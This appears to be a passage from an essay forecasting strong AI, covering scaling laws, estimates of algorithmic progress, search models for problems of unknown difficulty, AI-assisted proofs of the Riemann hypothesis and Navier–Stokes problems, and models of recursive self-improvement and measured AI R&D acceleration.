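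The losses of o1 and o3 are almost the same as GPT-4o's, but these two models reason at length before answering. As Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes, much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which companies apply after the first stage of training and which the loss does not measure. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 and scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's figures have the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, and their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. (The two companies measure loss on different texts, so nobody can compare 0.279 with 0.904.)

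Loss has also fallen unevenly over time. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and then dropped. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes this as proof that the first stage of training can still yield improvements. But as 机器之心 reports, capability scores did not accelerate nearly as much, so the relationship between loss and ability has also changed.

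### How much of the progress comes from algorithms

A scaling law describes a single training method, and algorithmic progress shifts the whole curve. The oldest well-known measurement of this progress is a 44-fold fall, between 2012 and 2019, in the compute needed to train a neural network to a fixed level of performance on image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared this with Moore's law, which would have made hardware only 11 times as efficient over the same period.

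Epoch AI's estimate of sixfold a year for recent models rests on a simple equation. Let F be a model's training compute and S its score on the combined benchmark scale. Then

S = k·ln F + b

where k measures how much extra computing helps and b the quality of the algorithms. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a generation differ in size but share a recipe. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they could work out b for every other model, and among the leading ones it rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

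The total rise in the leading scores was 0.55 a year, so algorithms accounted for a little over half of it. The remainder corresponds to training runs growing about 4.5-fold a year, which is reassuringly close to their measured growth. The weak point is k, because each Llama generation has only four models and the estimated gain ranges from none to fiftyfold a year depending on which generation is used.

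Other methods give different estimates of algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analysed hundreds of models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using public recipes from 2019 to 2025 on public text collections from the same years. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may therefore be careful selection of training text, which supports Brooks more than Sutton.

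MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a high-end estimate of how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. A commenter on the post objected that a few wasteful large models, such as Grok 3, drive the result. When one company first reaches a level by brute force, the next can easily reach it with less compute.

| Source | Period | Less computing for the same result, per year |
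|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019, images | 1.7-fold |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025, small language models | 1.9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023, extrapolated from experiments | 2.1-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Epoch AI | leading models to 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025, catching up | 16- to 60-fold |

The figure for Patel and Han assumes that gains from text and from models multiply. Some of the spread reflects real change, since only the later periods include reasoning models. But much of it comes from differences in what each source holds fixed.

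### Gains that appear only at scale

Epoch AI's equation assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of computing for small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing recent improvements from a small transformer. Most had each saved less than half of the computing. Together with the switch from LSTMs, the improvements had made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The researchers could find no gain near 22,000-fold at that scale.

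They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to get within 3.4 of the lowest possible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. With α at 0.093, a transformer takes 27 times as much computing to go from the first level to the second, so an LSTM takes about 100 times as much. The two curves have different slopes, so the gap between them widens as computing budgets grow.

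Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the total gain is 3,360-fold. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352 and the corrected division of the budget for a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. About half a dozen smaller changes, including better optimizers and mixture of experts, account for the remaining factor of 2.6. On this account, algorithmic progress came mainly from two changes, whose value grew as companies spent more. Anyone still working with 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from better algorithms in a decade, which is less than they would have gained from better chips.

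The models were small, which is a reason for caution, because a slight error in the LSTM's exponent grows large when extrapolated over several powers of ten. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also looked for changes in the exponents and found hardly any. But it relied on published models, in which better algorithms and bigger budgets arrived together, whereas Gundlach and colleagues varied one thing at a time. Their result is therefore more convincing for the transformer, though it doesn't cover reinforcement learning or anything else after 2023.

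If they are right, the usual practice of multiplying growth in computing by growth in efficiency counts some of the same progress twice. A series of ever larger transformers seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, even without any new ideas, but gains nothing when compared with earlier transformers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version in which better algorithms raise ability only where there is enough training compute to exploit them.

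This distorts a forecast more when people measure efficiency less often. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company trains with 10^25 FLOP one year and 3 × 10^25 the next. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. Tested at the old scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. The exaggeration is modest over one year, but it can be most of the measured gain over a decade in which budgets grow a millionfold.

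### Algorithms lead, but the search for them uses computing

Kaplan, who helped to find the scaling laws, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years, so much so that the model's loss is now a much better guide to its ability than the amount of computing used to train it. He thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run. Forecasts that extrapolate the size of the largest run, as Cotra's did, therefore rely on a quantity that matters less than it used to.

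Kaplan also calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use it to run experiments, generate training text and carry out reinforcement learning. Some of the hardware once used for the final run is now used to search for better methods. The attempts in the arithmetic at the start are now experiments run on computers, so researchers with more chips can make more attempts.

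Ideas vary widely in how much computing they take to discover. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations in two recent language models and found that about half could have come from researchers with no more than eight modern AI chips. But the computing needed for the most demanding ones was doubling every year. Gundlach and colleagues add a reason to expect this. An innovation that helps only at scale looks unimpressive or even harmful in a small test, so researchers with little computing may discard it. For example, someone who had compared a small transformer with an LSTM in 2012 might have seen little reason to pursue the transformer.

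Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume in their forecast that investment in computing also produces better algorithms. Under that assumption, a slowdown in chips would slow AI progress both directly and by slowing the improvement of algorithms. The trends in computing and algorithms can be roughly measured separately, but nobody has seen the algorithmic trend continue for long after growth in computing stopped.

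### Is there now a systematic method?

Most of the older objections to predicting strong AI from hardware trends assumed that nobody knew how to build it. Some researchers think that is no longer true. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI only looks like a collection of separate techniques. He thinks most of them harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. An anonymous summary of a talk by Kaplan, *Scaling Laws and the Road to Human-Level AI*, similarly credits progress more to systematic ways of improving AI than to researchers' cleverness. If this is correct, how soon strong AI arrives depends on budgets and engineering.

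In early 2025 most AI researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce strong AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field (AAAI 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought scaling was unlikely or very unlikely to succeed, and more than 60% expected human-like reasoning to need symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and statements. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in universities and only 19% in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. People who had never trained a very large model may have underestimated what one could do, though company researchers had money and reputations that depended on the opposite answer.

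The sceptics had good arguments. The scaling laws guarantee only a lower loss. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and much valuable work has no such check. Present systems also learn little on the job. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that companies could take on an AI worker more easily than a person, since they could copy one that had already proved itself. The world pays knowledge workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, and the essay estimates that AI companies earned about a ten-thousandth of that. It concludes that the models were nowhere near as capable as human workers. This is good evidence that strong AI had not arrived by 2025, but weaker evidence about whether the same methods would eventually produce it.

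The events of 2026 favour the sceptics on the question as it was worded. Companies did not get from GPT-4o to current systems by making the same thing bigger. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest attempt to improve through scale alone, achieved less than smaller changes in training did. Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated is close to what the 76% believed.

The year's evidence, however, went against them on timing. Many people had concluded from the survey that strong AI was far off, because new ideas arrive slowly and unpredictably. The ideas came within months, and most refined the same approach, in which a large network learns to predict and then practises. According to 机器之心, Claude models built that way rose from 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index in February 2025 to 179.4 in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress had sped up on three of its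 four measures of ability, mainly because of reasoning models. Respondents who expected symbolic methods to matter can point to the programs that check AI-written proofs, although neural networks find the proofs.

Pachocki's position also has a problem. A systematic method should make progress on a schedule, but OpenAI's loss barely changed for three years before it began to fall seven times as fast. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a similar burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, possibly as early as 2027 and partly thanks to AI, so he is still describing a search.

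By the strict definition, nobody has a systematic method for strong AI, because nobody can say in advance what loss or how much practice would be enough. Developers do have something close to one for tasks with checkable answers. The disagreement has narrowed to how many more major ideas are needed and how fast they will come. On a generous count, there were three between 2012 and 2024: the transformer, the corrected scaling rule and training models to reason. That is one every four years. Choosing the successes after the fact probably overstates the rate, but someone who accepts it and thinks two more ideas are missing would expect to wait about eight years rather than a century.

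## Famous mathematical problems solved with AI

Counting past ideas gives a waiting time only if the remaining ideas are about as hard to find as the earlier ones. In mathematics, researchers often don't know whether this is true. At the start of 2026, decades of attempts to solve the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem had failed, and nobody knew how hard the problems were or had a method known to settle them. People working with AI have since solved both. These problems are therefore a good test of how growing resources affect a search of unknown length. A major limitation is that a computer can check a proof exactly but cannot do the same for strong AI.

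### The same chance for every doubling

In Cotton-Barratt's 2014 threshold model, people may not know a problem's search difficulty, D, even to within an order of magnitude. As a rough criterion for such ignorance, he suggests that D should have at most a 30% chance of falling in any given tenfold range.

Suppose someone thinks that D lies between x and y, and finds every factor of ten in that range equally plausible. The logarithm of D is then spread evenly between log x and log y. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is the share of that range already covered:

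log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Doubling z always raises its logarithm by log 2, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount, log 2 / log(y/x), to the chance of success.

A conjecture might need anything from ten to a million years of mathematicians' work, a range of five factors of ten. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall within each factor, going from 10 years of work to 100 has a 20% chance of solving the conjecture, the same as going from 100,000 to a million. Each doubling adds 6 percentage points. If 1,000 years of work have already failed, three factors of ten remain and the next doubling has a 10% chance of success.

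When total effort doubles at a fixed interval, the chance of success rises by a steady amount each year. Davidson found much the same by counting percentage increases. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that exponentially growing resources should also produce only linear progress in a field with many unrelated problems. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher described this pattern in 1978 from counts of first-rate scientific discoveries, and drug approvals in the United States have followed it too. New fields may progress faster. Roland Wagner-Döbler counted leading contributors to research and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones, where doubling effort achieves more.

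Conjectures fit the model fairly well. AI Impacts' data suggest that mathematicians have settled a roughly constant share of notable open conjectures each year, even as the number of mathematicians grew. From these data, Davidson estimated that an open conjecture has a 1 in 170 chance of being settled each year. At that rate, half of all conjectures are still open after about 118 years. If total effort grew by 4.3% a year, Davidson's figure for a typical field, it doubled about every 16 years, and mathematicians settled 9% of the remaining conjectures during each doubling.

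The model gives implausible results at the edges of the range. With an upper limit of a million years, it implies that a search that has failed for 500,000 years is certain to succeed within the next doubling. Fallenstein and Mennen's Pareto distribution has no upper limit, and it gives each doubling the same chance of success, 1 − 2^(−v), however many have failed. That chance is 50% when v is 1, and the 10% in the example corresponds to a v of about 0.15. Cotton-Barratt thinks an upper limit is easier to guess than v.

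Other knowledge can also make the spread of probability uneven. If people have a slow method that is sure to work, as a rerun of evolution might be, much of the probability belongs at the amount of effort that method needs. If the job includes a long routine part, small amounts of effort cannot be enough. And if the goal may be impossible, a forecaster has to multiply every probability by the chance that it is possible.

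### A bad idea or a hard problem

Cotton-Barratt's model treats effort as a single quantity, but researchers also choose which ideas to work on. The economist Nicholas Wu studies that choice in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026). One of his examples is a computer scientist trying to build AGI, who may not know which design could work or how large the system would have to be.

In Wu's model, each new approach is valid with probability ν and otherwise flawed. A flawed approach never succeeds. A valid one succeeds at an average rate λ, which is higher if the problem is easy. When the solver knows λ, the chance that an approach is valid after an amount of effort K has failed is

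νe^(−λK) / (νe^(−λK) + 1 − ν)

The best policy is then to give every approach the same amount of effort, drop it and never go back.

Solvers who don't know λ cannot tell whether their approach is invalid or the problem is hard. In Wu's example, 75% of approaches are valid and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach takes six months on average if the problem is easy and a year if it is hard. After 1.06 years of failure, the first approach has a 26% chance of being valid if the problem is easy and a 51% chance if it is hard, or 41% overall.

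The solver should now spend 1.06 years on a second approach. If that fails too, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 69%, and the chance that the first approach was valid goes back up to 43%, because difficulty now explains more of the first approach's failure. A new approach also becomes less attractive. So the solver should return to both old approaches for about seven weeks before looking for a third.

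Researchers similarly abandoned neural networks and later returned to them, but they returned mainly because hardware had become faster, a factor Wu's model leaves out.

Failing to solve a problem for a long time is a poor measure of its difficulty. If the solver keeps working on the same two approaches and gets nowhere, the most likely explanation becomes that both are flawed. Work on a flawed approach provides no information about the problem's difficulty, so the probability that the problem is hard drifts back towards 50%. For the same reason, the seventy years without strong AI may be weak evidence that it is hard to build.

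### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros of the zeta function that determine the prime numbers lie on a single vertical line. If about 1 in 170 open conjectures is resolved each year, 37% should still be open after 167 years, so the age of the Riemann hypothesis was not evidence that it was exceptionally difficult. Nobody has counted the failed attempts to prove it, but Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that claimed proofs appear every year and that almost all are wrong.

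Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. That many failures make a success rate above about 0.5% per idea unlikely, but they are compatible with any lower rate, including zero.

Sumner, who mostly provided encouragement, told Claude to try again. About 60 copies then worked for a day and a half and proved a weaker result, that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line. The previous best figure was 41.6%. The new proof combined published results by several mathematicians.

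Anthropic did not expect these techniques to settle the hypothesis itself. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. TechSpot reported that the mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from such approaches to the full hypothesis.

Three months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. Maynard may still have been right about the August techniques, because the new proof builds on a different argument, which Stepanov had used on a related problem, the Riemann hypothesis over function fields. According to Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he planned to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right full-scale version, and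 then Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result on Stepanov determinants, to 16 November.

That is less than six weeks, but Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises reporting that Alpöge had worked with Claude for months and that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that this result, unlike other recent results, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise.

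Cotton-Barratt had suggested that people can sometimes understand a problem well enough to rule out an imminent solution. In August the experts could tell that one approach would not work, but this turned out to be little evidence about whether other approaches would.

### A hundred agent-years in four days

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each one.

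OpenAI announced on 8 September that it had found such a blow-up. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began on 1 September, after OpenAI researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* adds that OpenAI's mathematicians directed about 10,000 AI agents in the effort.

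The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's figures. The agents reached their proof after about 88 hours, and another model needed 17 more to put it into a form that a computer could check. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they did 100 years of work in under four days. They produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, more than 4,000 times as many as Claude had used on the Riemann hypothesis in August. Another 170 billion went on the other problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. It stayed open for more than ten weeks afterwards, so OpenAI's search also failed there.

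Mathematicians had already done much of the preparation. The agents used forcing, an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Scientific American. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with Alpöge on the same problem, alleges that OpenAI learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies having seen their work, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

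*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI's proof covers a fluid under a smooth outside force and leaves the unforced problem open. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force.

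The rumours may have mattered as much as the agents. When people hear that someone has solved such a problem, they stop fearing that it will take another century, which lowers the upper limit y in Cotton-Barratt's model. People searching for strong AI have only the brain as a similar hint.

### Problems by the thousand

On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematics by an internal model. According to Li and colleagues, it contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%.

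This figure is especially useful because it includes the failures. Companies announce their successes one at a time and seldom say how many other problems they tried. Mathematicians who settled 1 in 170 problems a year would take about 16 years to settle 9% of a list. The comparison favors the model, because the 372 include partial results and most of the problems were presumably less famous than those in AI Impacts' data. People may never have spent much time on some of them.

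The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squeezes space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this factor is the same everywhere and is not zero, another polynomial map can undo the first. On 19 July Alpöge announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5, without a huge search. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that Anthropic had released the model to the public only a few weeks earlier.

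*Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that other mathematicians had verified the counterexample by the next morning. They only had to compute one determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place. Finding the map is harder. Even among maps of three variables with degree at most seven and every coefficient equal to −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10^172 candidates. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

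The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions, which also explains why earlier attempts to prove it there failed. In Wu's terms, these attempts were flawed approaches, and their number did not indicate how hard the problem was.

### More attempts or better ones

Six of the Millennium problems were still open at the start of 2026. If each had a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of two or more being solved in the same year was about 1 in 2,000. The Clay Institute had fixed its list in 2000, so nobody can have picked these problems afterwards to make the year look remarkable. The year's results therefore suggest that the chance of solving them had risen.

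The amount of work the agents did does not by itself explain their success. Suppose that mathematicians had already put 1,000 years of work into Navier–Stokes and that solving it would take at most a million, as in the earlier example. If an agent-year were worth the same as a mathematician's year, the agents' 100 years of work would have had a 1.4% chance of success. For a 50% chance, they would have had to do the equivalent of about 30,000 years of mathematicians' work, so each agent-year would have to be worth about 300 human ones. Alternatively, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa may have left much less to do than the model assumes. OpenAI also tried several problems at once, which makes one success less surprising.

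The October results are clearer evidence that individual attempts had improved. Most of the problems got a single prompt, so repeated attempts cannot explain the 9% success rate. The number of problems attempted still mattered for the total solved, because no mathematician has time to try 4,000. On the Riemann hypothesis, hundreds of ideas failed in August and OpenAI's agents failed in September before someone with the right expertise chose a promising direction. OpenAI said that a "step change" in its model was one reason it started the September effort.

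Improvements in AI models also explain why the results came so close together. In Cotton-Barratt's model, each problem has its own threshold, and steady growth in effort should produce a steady trickle of solutions. But a new AI model raises the chance of success on thousands of problems at once. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that treating all resources as alike was a simplification, and this was the part of his model that failed in 2026.

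Companies used the growth in computing both to train better models and to run thousands of copies of them. But nobody could have predicted from the computing trend how good the next model would be at mathematics. An exponential trend can greatly affect a search without predicting when it will succeed.

### What exact checking makes possible

Alpöge's proof was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes how Rubinstein and others tested it. They compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a second checker written by different programmers. Five days after the release, a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and six checkers accepted it.

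People understood much less of the argument. Rubinstein's draft explanation was 265 pages long on 22 November and still lacked full written proofs of thirteen statements. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the outline in Alpöge's announcement read as if "an insane person" had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Without Lean, mathematicians might have needed years to decide whether the proof was right, or might never have tried.

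A reliable check matters even more during the search than after it. Suppose one attempt in a million succeeds, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones.

| Chance of accepting a wrong answer | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| Zero | All |
| 1 in a million | Half |
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in about 1,000 |
| 1 in a hundred | 1 in about 10,000 |

When a check is exact, unreliable agents can make any number of wild guesses without risk. When it is 99% reliable, a person has to look through about 10,000 false successes to find a real one, and running more agents produces more false successes as well as more real ones. Growth in computing therefore helps much less when nobody can check the results easily. In the first table of this argument, where a trillion attempts took 57 years, recognising each failure took no effort.

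Even in mathematics, automated checking covers only part of the work. People had to confirm that the formal statement in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis. Torres lists this among four questions the checkers had to answer. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. Many of the manuscripts, but not all, came with Lean proofs, and Li and colleagues caution against counting the manuscripts as independently certified breakthroughs.

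Strong AI has no formal definition that a system can be checked against. "Virtually any cognitive task" includes running a company, developing a research idea over several years and calming an angry customer, and any test can sample only a few such tasks. For some of them, even experts need months to judge whether an attempt succeeded.

The search for strong AI has some advantages over the search for a proof. An AI system that can do half of the tasks is plainly better than one that can do a third, whereas a proof with a gap is not a proof. Developers can see such improvements and build on them, as evolution did. They can also use a system without first proving that it can do everything. The lack of an exact check still makes the search slower and its end harder to recognize.

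### Tasks that nobody can check quickly

How much slower is disputed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks of the first kind, where progress has been fastest. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers.

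If they are right, the mathematical results of 2026 are a poor guide to strong AI, because mathematics is among the easiest kinds of work to check. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can find an extremely elusive answer when a machine can check it, but is much weaker evidence that AI can decide which questions are worth answering.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that AI can be worse at some tasks and still be improving at them. He estimates that it is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. On one set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. On another test, experts score philosophical arguments and AI models try to match their scores. On the current trend, the models would reach the experts' own level in the first half of 2028. Todd also argues that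 tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, and that the usual training methods therefore still work on fuzzier tasks but take longer.

His examples are good evidence that progress is not confined to mathematics and code. But they are all tasks that somebody found a way to score, so they are easier to check than much ordinary work, and 16% is still low. The rejected papers are a more direct test of open-ended research, though they come from a first round of experiments with agents that newer models will soon replace.

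The date of strong AI depends more on how fast AI improves at open-ended work than on how far that work now lags behind its mathematics. If AI is two years behind on open-ended work and improves at it as fast as it does at mathematics, it will reach its present mathematical standard there in about two years. At half that speed it will take about four, and the gap will have widened by then. Strong AI has to manage virtually every task, so its arrival depends on the tasks AI is slowest to master, which are likely to be those where an attempt takes longest to judge.

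## AI systems that speed up AI research

In the arithmetic at the start, people thought of the attempts and computers ran them. Faster hardware could therefore help only up to a point, because it doesn't speed up human thinking. An AI system that does the thinking removes this limit. More chips can then run more copies of the system as well as more experiments, and a better model improves every copy. The number of attempts then grows with the success of earlier attempts as well as with computing power.

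AI systems that speed up AI research can greatly shorten a long search. In the first table, a search that starts at 1,000 attempts a year and doubles its rate every two years takes 17 years to reach a million attempts and 57 years to reach a trillion. If instead the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes 0.763 times as long as the one before, any number of doublings fits within 2/(1 − 0.763), or about 8.4, years. The search would then reach a million attempts in about 8.1 years and a trillion in about 8.4.

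People call this feedback recursive self-improvement, and its runaway form an intelligence explosion. Doubling times get shorter only if research effort grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

### The equation for new ideas

Davidson's forecast from past failures used a simple equation from the economics of research. A slightly more general version is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

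where A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures the returns to effort, since doubling E multiplies progress by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If A doubles and effort stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A falls by a factor of 2^β. Davidson's version had λ equal to 1 and wrote φ for 1 − β.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, E is proportional to A, because software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips. The equation then becomes

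dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ through extra labour and divides it by 2^β through harder ideas. If the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, the extra labour wins, every doubling is shorter than the last, and A reaches infinity in a finite time. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

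Li and colleagues take their values from a September 2026 working paper by Chan, Pachocki, Hinton and others, which puts λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, making r about 1.386. Another estimate gives a 90% credible interval for r of 0.727 to 2.094. The table keeps β at 1.01 and assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues do.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold gain) |
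|---|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | 1.21 times as long | 25 months | 10 years |
| 1 | the same | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.386 | 0.76 times as long | 12 days | 18 months |
| 2.094 | 0.46 times as long | 3 hours | 8 months |

The λ value of 1.40 is generous. It means that doubling the labour produces 2.6 times as much progress, but researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, r would be 0.99 and there would be no runaway.

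No real quantity becomes infinite, and Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed with just over eight billion people alive, because population growth began to slow within a decade of the forecast. AI software must also eventually reach limits. Forethought, a research organisation, guesses in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that once AI has fully automated AI research, software efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 powers of ten. At the recent pace of about one power of ten a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress. Forethought gives a 60% chance that progress would accelerate along the way.

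A system that can do all AI research must already be close to strong AI, so the value of r mostly affects what happens after such a system exists. When strong AI arrives depends more on how much AI speeds up research while people are still involved, which researchers have begun to measure.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and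 October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from every developer are included. METR suggests this may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, which would exaggerate the acceleration since, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

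The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, with no other change of pace. The unreleased models are evidence against that reading, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. The distinction matters for extrapolation because a larger model gives a one-off gain, while a steeper trend can continue.

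METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure for its forecasts. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

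Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A better training method can also raise the pace without AI doing any of the research, and reasoning models had already caused the speed-up that Epoch AI found in April.

### How much faster the researchers must be

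If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have helped individual researchers far more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates how much in three steps.

1. Progress comes from growth in training compute as well as from better algorithms. If each used to supply half of it, doubling the total without extra growth in compute requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
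2. Researchers need computing to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must rise four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help just to keep up the new pace. After several months, they may need about ten times their original labour.

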